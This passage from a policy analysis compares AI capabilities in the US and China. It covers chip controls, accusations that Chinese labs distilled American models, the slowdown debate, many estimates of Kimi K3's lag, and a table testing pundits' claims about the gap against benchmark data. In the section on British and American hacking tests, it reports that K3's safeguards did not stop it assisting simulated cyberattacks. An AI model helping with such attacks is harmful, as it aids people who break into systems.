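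Smuggling has affected the gap more than licensed sales have so far. If a third of China's computing power is smuggled, the same formula suggests that China would be two to three and a half months further behind without the smuggling. The seizure announced in December 2025 hardly changes this, because $160 million buys only some 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each, less than 1 percent of Epoch's estimate.

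The available figures support a modest case for tighter controls. Enforcement could plausibly add a few months to the lead, but reaching the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would take much more than that. The November rule offers a partial test. If rented chips were keeping Chinese labs close, the lag should start growing around late 2027. The result will be hard to interpret, though, because Chinese chipmakers plan to expand over the same period and distillation may continue.

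### The distillation advisory

In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, of building their models on American ones (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. They say the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They describe resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

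American labs had made similar accusations in February. According to Just Security, Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In an April White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American labs get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

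The agencies went further, calling distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They said it led to "significantly shorter" development times but did not say how much shorter. If they are right, the gap is small mostly because the Chinese companies have access to American models, and neither selling chips nor banning them would change the gap much.

Some of the agencies' evidence doesn't fit the dates. They list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of those came out after R1, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the later versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but then the list doesn't explain the breakthrough of January 2025.

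They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and K3 on 16 July. In between, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). That left Moonshot with about two and a half weeks of access, which is hardly enough time to build a model, though it could have refined a nearly finished one.

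The amount of distilled text is also small. If an average exchange is 2,000 tokens long, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. But labs use distilled text mainly in the last stages of training, where a small amount of good data can change a model's behaviour a lot, so the small quantity doesn't show that distillation had little effect.

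Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, argued in his newsletter Interconnects that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He thought Moonshot was solving the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic, and cited its claim that changes to the model's design and training had made scaling about 2.5 times more efficient than for Kimi K2. He also offered an explanation that doesn't involve theft. It is cheaper to catch up than to invent the next approach, and Chinese labs can spend more of their chips on training because they have fewer customers to serve. (Lin Junyang's account of Alibaba in January was the opposite, so this may be truer of Moonshot.)

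Lambert wrote seven weeks before the agencies published their evidence, and because he favours open models, he had some reason to play down distillation. The agencies' job is to warn companies, and they may have information that they didn't publish. Their published evidence shows that distillation was widespread, but not that Chinese labs would be far behind without it.

### The argument that no lead lasts

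*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the belief, shared by most participants in the chip debate, that a lead is worth a great deal. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the idea that a country should drop safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri rejects all three assumptions the idea depends on: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down enough to matter, and that winning the race makes a country safer.

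Most of the evidence on whether leads last comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model on Arena fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, and on a set of mathematics problems it fell from 24.3 points to 1.6. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China in this period and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

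Abiri gives several reasons why money and chips didn't preserve the gap. The price of getting answers from a model of a given quality fell 280-fold in less than two years. Almost two-thirds of the major models released in 2023 were open. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China, and people take know-how with them when they change jobs.

These figures exaggerate how far the gap closed. Arena percentages depend on an arbitrary zero point, and old tests stop separating models once the best ones get nearly everything right. China's lag in months has also grown at times since then. American developers lose each advantage quickly but have kept gaining new ones.

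Abiri's claim that a big advantage in resources gives only a short lead is better supported. If one side has ten times as much computing power, and effective computing power grows by a factor of four to 12 a year, the formula gives a lead of only 11 to 20 months.

Abiri lists three answers to this from people who want to race: frontier data centres cost billions, chip controls hold rivals back, and customers find it hard to switch from a model built into their software. The second depends on the points about controls made earlier in this section. The third protects a company's sales more than a country's technical lead.

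A stronger reply is that a short lead could be enough. It might leave time to set rules for AI, as Anthropic hopes, and if AI begins to speed up its own development, whoever is a few months ahead then could extend their lead. Abiri partly accepts this, writing that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure or make decisive advances in defence. So the argument depends partly on what a country would do with the year, which benchmarks don't measure. Abiri's paper argues for safety rules and takes no side on selling chips, though Huang could use its evidence.

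### Slowing down in autumn 2026

The same disagreement returned on 12 September 2026, when Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him that day, Parekh reported. Huang had come out against a slowdown two days earlier.

Alongside his slowdown plan, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wanted a wider lead so that American labs could go more slowly. Others cited the lead as an argument against his plan. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that America would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state outlet's reprint of a Global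 Times article. Leavy (2026) made the same objection in the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Johnson's objection works against a complete stop, but much less well against a slower pace. Suppose that Chinese labs start from the 5.15-point gap on Epoch's September scores and improve at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, whatever the Americans do:

| American pace | Time until China draws level |
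|---|---|
| Complete stop | 4.4 months |
| Half speed | 9 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 18 months |

The assumption is probably too generous to China. If its labs learn partly by distilling American models, they would slow down too, because they would have less to copy. The table also leaves out unreleased models. On the other hand, American labs might not achieve anything useful on safety in nine months.

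Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, and might escape human control, it isn't clear why the United States would still control it after winning the race.

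Amodei told CBS News that the hardest problem with his proposal was what to do if China chose not to slow down. The Chinese government showed no interest. Chinese commentators saw the proposal as another attempt to hold China back, and the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Six weeks later, Anthropic told its investors that it wouldn't slow down alone.

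## Kimi K3 in July 2026: one model, many estimates

Speakers usually judge China's lag in AI at different times and with different models in mind, which makes it hard to tell how much they actually disagree. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within about a week journalists, researchers, cabinet members and rival labs had all judged it. Their estimates of the lag ranged from nothing to about eight months.

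K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, and Moonshot's previous models had one trillion. Customers could use K3 through Moonshot's service from the first day, but the company didn't plan to publish the weights until 27 July, and its servers were overloaded. Most early opinions therefore relied on published scores and a few hours of use. President Xi Jinping opened China's main AI conference the day after the release, and Fortune (2026) described the timing as unlikely to be a coincidence.

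Moonshot wrote that K3's overall performance still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also published results from 35 tests, in which K3 beat Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of those tests measured vision or agentic work (tasks in which a model takes many steps with software tools), and none measured hacking or the handling of very long documents. Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, so it had a reason to claim more, but independent testers could have disproved a bolder claim within a day.

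### Estimates from zero to eight months

An Axios headline declared that China had "just erased" America's lead. In the article, Axios wrote more cautiously that K3 had caught up with models that "defined the U.S. frontier just weeks ago", and that new American models could restore some distance. The evidence came from votes on Arena, where K3 ranked first in front-end coding (the visible part of websites) and beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in the general ranking.

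Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in "China has caught up in frontier AI" that the US lead over China in AI, usually estimated at six to eight months, had shrunk to "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, estimated the gap at three to five months in Interconnects, down from six to nine months. He cited several rankings and thought K3 was the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1. Lambert warned that many people who shape the discussion have an incentive to talk down the best open models. He has an incentive to talk them up, but he still estimated a longer gap than Fedasiuk did.

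Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, found K3 about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. That implies a lag of three and a half to six and a half months.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, estimated at least four months and most likely six in *On Kimi K3*. He gave several reasons:

- K3 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, so the gap had to be more than three months.
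- Moonshot ran every test at the model's maximum effort, and he expected K3 to do worse in practical use than on tests.
- An unofficial score on Epoch's index put K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

He also thought K3 was further behind in pre-training than in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks. Mowshowitz reported that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had compared K3's pre-training with that of Anthropic's 2025 models and estimated that K3's was about eight months behind. If so, K3 was strongest in post-training, which is the easiest part to copy from other models' outputs.

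Mowshowitz also had a stake in the argument. He complained that people use each strong Chinese release to argue against regulating AI or for selling chips to China, and he opposes both positions. He thought Axios was wrong to treat one ranking as proof that the whole lead had gone.

### How each test produces its own lag

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models | Lag it implies at K3's release |
|---|---|---|---|
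| Arena, front-end coding | 1,679 | 1,631 (Fable 5), 1,618 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | None |
| Artificial Analysis index | 57 | 60 (Fable 5), 59 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5 to 7 weeks |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 157 | About 162 | 4.4 months |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | About 39% | Close to 90% | More than 7 months |

Axios' headline fits only the first row. The scores come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. By the usual formula, a 48-point lead means that voters would prefer K3's web page to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. The lead is real and would matter to a web designer, but it doesn't show how K3 handles problems that voters can't judge by looking at the result. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told Fortune that K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year", though a surprising result also brings attention to Arena.

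The estimate of "a matter of weeks" comes from the second row. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests in its index, most of them about useful work. K3 scored 57, one point above Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, and three points below Fable 5, released on 9 June. The American frontier therefore reached K3's level between five and seven weeks before K3's release. scaling01 thought the index was a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability, because agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of it.

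Everyday usefulness may be the right measure for a business. K3 cost $0.94 per task on the index, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). This difference in cost explains the investors' alarm better than any estimate of the lag. But the saving depended on the job. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that K3 ranked second to Fable 5 on the company's private test of office work, but cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

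Epoch's index showed a longer lag because it covers more kinds of ability, including hard mathematics. By its 1 September scores, the American frontier had passed K3's level in early March, 4.4 months before K3 came out. In July, scaling01 compared the two countries' trend lines instead of individual models and estimated a lag of about six months. Lambert's range includes Epoch's figure, and Mowshowitz's best guess matches scaling01's.

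K3 did worst on FrontierMath, where scaling01 found it still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model that was seven months old. OpenAI funded the test, but that doesn't explain the result, because Anthropic's models were also far ahead of K3.

In these results, K3 was further behind on harder problems. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, objected at the time that people were drawing quick conclusions from votes and from tests that the best models had nearly maxed out. He added that a good model which is months behind "looks like the future to many". Epoch's figure of four to five months is the most defensible for a general comparison of the two countries, since it is the only one in the table that combines easy and hard tests on one scale.

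All the estimates came at the moment most flattering to China. By 1 September K3's date-matched lag had grown from 4.4 months to 5.9.

### The British and American hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability on 23 July and updated it on 12 August.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code) | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
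| Attacks on a simulated company network: average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Tasks with the most serious outcome, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, had been the strongest open-weight model in this field. K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone.

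The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, which members of the public can't do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with the attacks, so an ordinary user might have got more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses. The scores measure the models' abilities, but the risk from each model also depends on who can use them.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation could explain why K3 was so much better at ordinary coding than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of advanced hacking. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the filters don't block mathematics and K3 was at least as far behind on FrontierMath. A simpler possibility is that K3 does poorly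 on any problem that needs long, difficult reasoning.

### How officials and American labs used the results

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick welcomed the joint assessment, posting that it showed K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models" and that the United States continued to lead. Epoch's index shows he was right about the overall position, but the assessment could not show this because it covered only hacking, one of K3's weakest subjects. A secure lead also makes his department's decisions on chip exports look sound.

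Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused more on how Moonshot had made K3 than on how good it was. On 21 July he told Fox Business that the government would examine whether prominent Chinese open-weight models contained stolen American technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day he wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, were "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. Michael Kratsios posted that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. PC Watch (2026) reproduced both posts.

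Neither man's argument depended on an estimate of the gap. Officials could have said that America was ahead if K3 had done badly, and when it did well they could say that Moonshot had stolen from the leader. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the export controls cover. That charge is harder for the administration to use because, if true, it means Lutnick's department failed to keep the chips from Moonshot.

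Moonshot probably did some distilling. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This is weak evidence by itself, since a model could pick up the habit from Claude's answers on the open web. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET at Georgetown University, China's commerce ministry rejected the charge outright but also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, a defence that better suits a company that distils.

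American labs had for months blamed distillation for China's progress, and Anthropic did so again after K3. But Ball wrote that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance, a notable concession from an OpenAI employee. He also said that public benchmarks were becoming less useful and that the difference at the true frontier shows up on very hard problems. This view suits OpenAI, whose models do best on such problems, but the FrontierMath scores support it. Many readers treated his posts as OpenAI's official line, and he said hostility had made it pointless to keep sharing his analysis there.

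People also used K3 to defend positions they already held. David Sacks argued that it showed the danger of regulating American AI, and Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that he had opposed such regulation for years. In his interview with Axios, Jensen Huang played down the threat to American companies.

### K3.1 Pro and the new index

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with more post-training. The article also reports allegations about paid influencers, which are a reason to distrust enthusiastic posts from that week. The model's test scores were still impressive, with only Claude Opus 5.5 scoring higher on the Artificial Analysis index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

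Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a new version.

| Model | Score on 23 October | Score on 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

When Artificial Analysis revised its index, K3.1 Pro went from two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 behind, though neither model had changed. Its distance from the leader grew from three points to 12. The revision added or upgraded five tests and dropped three, and 60 percent of the new index used private questions or answers. K3.1 Pro still had the best score on one test of coding and computer use, with 67 percent. But it scored 34 percent on the new test of scientific research, against 63 for GPT-6 Astra, and 37 percent on a revised set of expert questions, against 68 for Opus 5.5.

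The change has two likely causes. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, as Epoch had found, and harder tests leave more room for the best models to pull away. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) had argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so it is a mistake to measure all models with one fixed set. But the October change shows that an evaluator that keeps its tests up to date can't compare old scores with new ones. K3, which scored 57 in July, has 44 on a later version of the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*.

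Whether a July prediction held up also depends on which version of the index is used. scaling01 wrote that month that nobody would be talking about China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. By 23 October both were out. K3.1 Pro scored higher than either on the old index, but GPT-6 Astra was well ahead on the new one.

The old index also suggests that Moonshot had matched Mythos Preview by 23 October, six and a half months after Anthropic announced it. Elon Musk had forecast early 2027, and scaling01's central estimate for Moonshot was 23 December. This only partly tests these forecasts, because scaling01's was for Epoch's index and Mythos's reputation rested largely on hacking. Another hacking test wouldn't settle the question, because Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches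 upgraded Kimi model* (2026). A low score could mean that the model can't do the task or Moonshot trained it not to.

Later estimates in months varied less than those made in July. In September a report by Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Mozilla and Raschka compared open models with closed ones, which is close to comparing China with the United States because the strongest open models were Chinese. Including the 5.9 months for K3 on Epoch's index in September, the estimates range from three to six months. This range contradicts Axios' headline, suggests that Fedasiuk's "weeks" was too short, and is close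 to what Lambert and Mowshowitz estimated within days of K3's release.

The gap in points, however, has widened. In November Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, which put K3.1 Pro 19 points behind the best American model. Such a release doesn't change date-matched lags, so someone could cite Raschka's 93 days in early December to show that China was close, or the 19 points to show that America was pulling away.

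## Claims set beside measurements of the same date

Speakers usually give a figure for the AI gap on a day when nobody publishes a measurement. Epoch AI's scores include release dates, so readers can estimate how far behind China was on the day of each claim. The table below gives that estimate for 14 claims made between January 2025 and October 2026.

Each claim is compared with a measured range, because the best Chinese model nearly always falls between two American ones. The short end of the range counts from the release of the first American model that China hadn't matched, and the long end from the release of the last one it had matched. scaling01 calculated the range for Kimi K3 the same way. Scores within a point of each other count as tied, and where Epoch's older and newer scores disagree about which models are tied, the range covers both results. For spring 2026, the long end is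 CAISI's published figure of eight months.

On 3 December 2025, for example, Jensen Huang put the lead at "six months". On the scores Epoch had published by then, China had matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 8.3 months old, but not o3, which was 7.6 months old. On Epoch's later scores, China's Kimi K2 Thinking was level with o3 but not with o3-pro, which was 5.8 months old. Together, these scores give a range of 5.8 to 8.3 months, which includes Huang's figure. A claim counts as inside the range if any part of it comes within half a month of the range.

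| Date | Speaker | What the speaker compared | Interest, and the gap it favours | Claimed gap (months) | Measured gap (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Training dates of two models | Fundraising (long), chip controls (short) | 7–10 | 1.4–4.6 | Too long |
| Jan 2025 | David Sacks, White House | Models | More data centres (short) | 3–6 | 1.4–4.6 | Inside |
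| Mar 2025 | Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | Some core technologies | Selling a platform built on DeepSeek (short) | 3 | 3.2–6.4 | Inside |
| June 2025 | Sacks | Models | Lighter regulation (short) | 3–6 | 2.5–5.7 | Inside |
| June 2025 | Ren Zhengfei, Huawei | Single chips | Avoiding American sanctions (long) | One generation | None | Not scored: chips |
| Sept 2025 | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Chips or AI, unclear | Chip sales in China (short) | "Nanoseconds" | None | Not scored: no real figure, perhaps chips |
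| Dec 2025 | Huang | Models | Chip sales in China (short) | 6 | 5.8–8.3 | Inside |
| Jan 2026 | Lin Junyang, Alibaba | Which country's company will lead | Customers (short), chip imports (long) | 20 percent chance | None | Not scored: odds, not a gap |
| Jan 2026 | Donald Trump | AI in general | His own record (long) | "By a lot" | None | Not scored: no figure |
| Jan 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Models | Google's share price (long) | About 6 | 6.7–9.2 | Too short |
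| Jan 2026 | Arthur Mensch, Mistral | China and the West | Selling open models (short) | 0 ("parity") | 6.7–9.2 | Too short |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek | Its V4 Pro and American models, on tests it chose | Customers (short) | About 2 | 5.1–8 | Too short |
| June 2026 | Sacks, out of office | The two countries | No "FDA for AI" (short) | 6–9 | 6.3–8 | Inside |
| Oct 2026 | Jake Sullivan, former official | The two countries | His administration's chip controls (long) | About 6 | 5.9–6.8 | Inside |

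The two claims from late January 2026 are compared with Epoch's scores for 31 December, and Sullivan's with those for 1 September. The June 2025 range depends on counting o1 as level with DeepSeek's updated R1, and o1 qualifies by less than a tenth of a point. If it didn't, the range would be 5.7 to 8.9 months, and Sacks's claim would still just reach it.

### Six months, whatever the measurement

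Six of the ten scored claims are inside the range. Six months is the most common answer. Three speakers gave it as their figure, and Sacks included it in all three of his ranges.

A constant answer of "six months" would also have been inside the measured range six times out of ten. It would have missed the middle of the range by 1.6 months on average, compared with 2.5 months for the speakers. The speakers did worse mainly because of three big misses, by Amodei, Mensch and DeepSeek. The others were about as accurate as the constant answer.

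Three of the four claims outside the range understated China's lag, Hassabis's by less than a month and Mensch's and DeepSeek's by at least three months. All three were made between January and April 2026, after the lag had grown for half a year without a Chinese release that cut it much. The fourth, Amodei's, overstated the lag. He made it nine days after R1 came out, when the lag was close to its shortest.

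Neither the claims nor the measurements show the gap shrinking steadily over these two years. The middle of the measured range averaged 3.7 months for the four scored claims from the first half of 2025, and 7.2 months for the six made from December 2025 on. The average claim fell from 5.1 months to 4.6 because of Mensch's claim of zero and DeepSeek's of two months. The median claim rose from 4.5 months to six, a smaller increase than in the measurements.

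The change in the gap depends heavily on the starting date. The gap was at a low point in January 2025, but it roughly halved from May 2024, when China was 14 months behind. It also shrank in hacking, where the UK AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind by July 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity on Epoch's measure. The two institutes use different tests, so the later estimate doesn't show that the hacking gap had started to grow again.

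People who announce that the gap has closed also tend to overstate how wide it was before. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios wrote that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk's starting figure was six to eight months. The Chinese technology commentator She Zongming (佘, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("After two quiet months, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?"), wrote that K3 had cut the lag of open models behind closed ones from over a year to about four months. Four months is close to Epoch's figure for K3, but Epoch's central scores put the best open model only 6.3 months behind seven weeks before K3. The drop She described is therefore at least three times as large as the one Epoch's scores support.

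### Counting the matches

If interests explained the errors, speakers would understate the measured gap when they gain from a small one and overstate it when they gain from a large one. Amodei had reasons to want both a small gap and a large one, so his claim can't count for or against this explanation, which leaves nine claims to test it.

| Speaker | Interest favours | Claim compared with the middle of the range | Match |
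|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks, January 2025 | Short | 1.5 months longer | No |
| Lee, March 2025 | Short | 1.8 months shorter | Yes |
| Sacks, June 2025 | Short | 0.4 months longer | No |
| Huang, December 2025 | Short | 1.1 months shorter | Yes |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Long | 2 months shorter | No |
| Mensch, January 2026 | Short | 8 months shorter | Yes |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | Short | 4.6 months shorter | Yes |
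| Sacks, June 2026 | Short | 0.4 months longer | No |
| Sullivan, October 2026 | Long | 0.4 months shorter | No |

The errors match the speakers' interests in four of nine cases. Coin tosses would produce at least four matches about 75 percent of the time, so the count doesn't support the idea that interest explains the errors in general. If we ignore errors of less than half a month, which mean very little, the count is four out of six, and coin tosses would produce at least four matches about a third of the time.

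The four claims that match the measurements all come from people selling AI models, services or chips, and Hassabis is the only seller without a match. None of the four claims by Sacks and Sullivan matches, although both had policies to defend. One possible reason is that a seller's customers rarely check a claimed gap against Epoch's index, whereas a White House adviser can expect journalists to do so the same day. The pattern may also be a coincidence. We found it by looking at the results, and with so few speakers there is usually some way of dividing them that produces a pattern.

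The claims without a usable figure fit the theory better. "Nanoseconds" suggests a short lead, which is in Nvidia's interest, and "by a lot" suggests a long one, which is in Trump's. Ren's modesty about Huawei's chips also suggests a long lead, which suited a company under American sanctions. But it is hard to say that any of these claims was wrong.

### When the speaker's situation changed

A better test is to follow one person whose job, audience or business changed, because personality and habits of speech stay the same.

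Sacks returned from the White House to private life between his second and third claims. The midpoint of his estimate rose from 4.5 months to 7.5, and the midpoint of the measured range also rose by three months. He opposed AI regulation throughout.

Between September and December 2025, Huang's estimate of the gap went from "nanoseconds" to six months in about ten weeks, while his job and his interest stayed the same. The measured gap grew by a month or two in that time, far too little to explain the change. His audience is a more likely reason. He said "nanoseconds" to technology investors and gave the six-month figure at a security think tank, to an interviewer who had asked him to explain himself.

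Lee's estimate fell to three months and then lengthened again. Changes in his business or in the measured gap would each explain this, but because they happened together, we can't separate the two explanations.

Tang Jie of Zhipu sounded much more optimistic about China's progress in June 2026 than in January. In between, Zhipu's shares had risen more than fivefold, which would create a financial incentive for optimism. The measured gap had also shrunk by roughly a month, which could justify slightly more optimism, but hardly this much.

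### Other explanations for the figures

Speakers may be repeating a number they have heard. In December 2026, for example, Matt Pottinger gave seven months as the figure he usually hears. Copying would explain why Huang, Hassabis and Sullivan all said about six months on dates when the middle of the measured range was 7.1, 8 and 6.4 months. It would also explain why the typical claim moved less than the measurements did, since people can keep repeating a number after the measurements change. But people also say "six months" to mean roughly half a year, so the speakers may have agreed without copying.

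Some of the largest errors come from comparing different things. Amodei compared training dates, but his two models were released six months apart, which is much closer to the measured range. DeepSeek's figure of two months was correct on the tests it had picked. Those tests suited DeepSeek, so in this case its interest and the different comparison are the same explanation for the error.

Private knowledge is a poor explanation for the gap between executives' claims and the measurements. A lab leader who has seen unreleased models should think the American lead is longer than public tests show, yet Hassabis gave a figure shorter than the measured lead. Amodei's figure was longer than the measured lead, but he based it on models that anyone could use.

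"Nanoseconds", "fairytale" and "by a lot" are exaggerations for effect, and none of them includes a number of months. Speakers who did give a number were usually within two months of the middle of the range. People seem to exaggerate freely in words but become more careful when they have to name a figure that someone could check.

Copying and rounding explain the typical claim better than the speaker's interests do. Those interests are a better explanation for the claims by Mensch and DeepSeek, who made two of the three biggest errors.

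### How far to trust the table

The fourteen claims are a small, non-random sample. They come from people whom journalists quote often, and vivid remarks get more coverage. Sacks made three of the ten scored claims, and he gave three-month ranges, which are easier to get right than a single number. A different choice of claims could easily have produced six matches, or two.

The interests attributed to the speakers are also judgments, made with the claims already known. Google might have preferred to claim a short gap if it had been lobbying for something that month. Sullivan spoke at an event about a narrowing lead, where a small figure would have been a better warning.

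The measurements are not precise enough to separate most of the speakers. Epoch's scores have margins of error of two or three points, equal to 1.7 to 2.6 months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. If we widen every range by two months at each end, only the claims by Mensch and DeepSeek still fall outside them.

*How far behind are open models?* points out that a measured gap can be assigned to either of two dates. DeepSeek's R1 crossed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, which is a forward-looking lag for September 2024 and a backward-looking lag for January 2025. The table uses the later date, but a speaker's claim about the future should be compared with the forward-looking lag.

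The same analysis describes a bias that can make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to cross a threshold will often be one that got a lucky score, so if evaluators test more closed models than open ones, the closed models get more chances to be lucky early. scaling01 thinks measurements also understate the lead. American labs test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could hide about another month of lead, and benchmarks don't count the cost of running a model or the number of copies a country can run. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to correct for it.

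### Forecasts that have come due

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, who later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, told a Washington conference that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He was wrong about 2020, since his own commission judged in March 2021 that the United States was a few years ahead. He was also wrong about 2025, as the best Chinese model was still 8.5 months behind on Epoch's index on the last day of that year.

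Four months before Schmidt spoke, the Chinese government had published a more modest plan to lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2025 target is easy to meet because it covers only some technologies. China could reasonably point to open-weight models, since Epoch AI scored Alibaba's Qwen3 at 145 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 140 in late 2025.

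Lee's warning that GPT-5 might widen China's lag to a year or more was overstated, though the lag did grow after GPT-5 came out. Amodei was right that DeepSeek's closeness to the frontier in January 2025 would be temporary.

State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, forecast that a Chinese lab would take the lead at the frontier. By the report's count, Chinese models have reached the top five of Arena's overall ranking, but none has taken and held first place. K3 came first in front-end coding in July 2026, so the forecast might generously be called half right.

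Most of the forecasts people argue about are still running.

| Forecast | Made by | Due | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| China matches Anthropic's Mythos within a year, or in early 2027 | Amodei, April 2026; Musk, June 2026 | By April 2027 | K3 was about five points short on Epoch's index, and K3.1 Pro drew level on another index in October |
| Z.ai matches Mythos on Epoch's index | scaling01, July 2026 | 31 December 2026 | Z.ai's next flagship is late |
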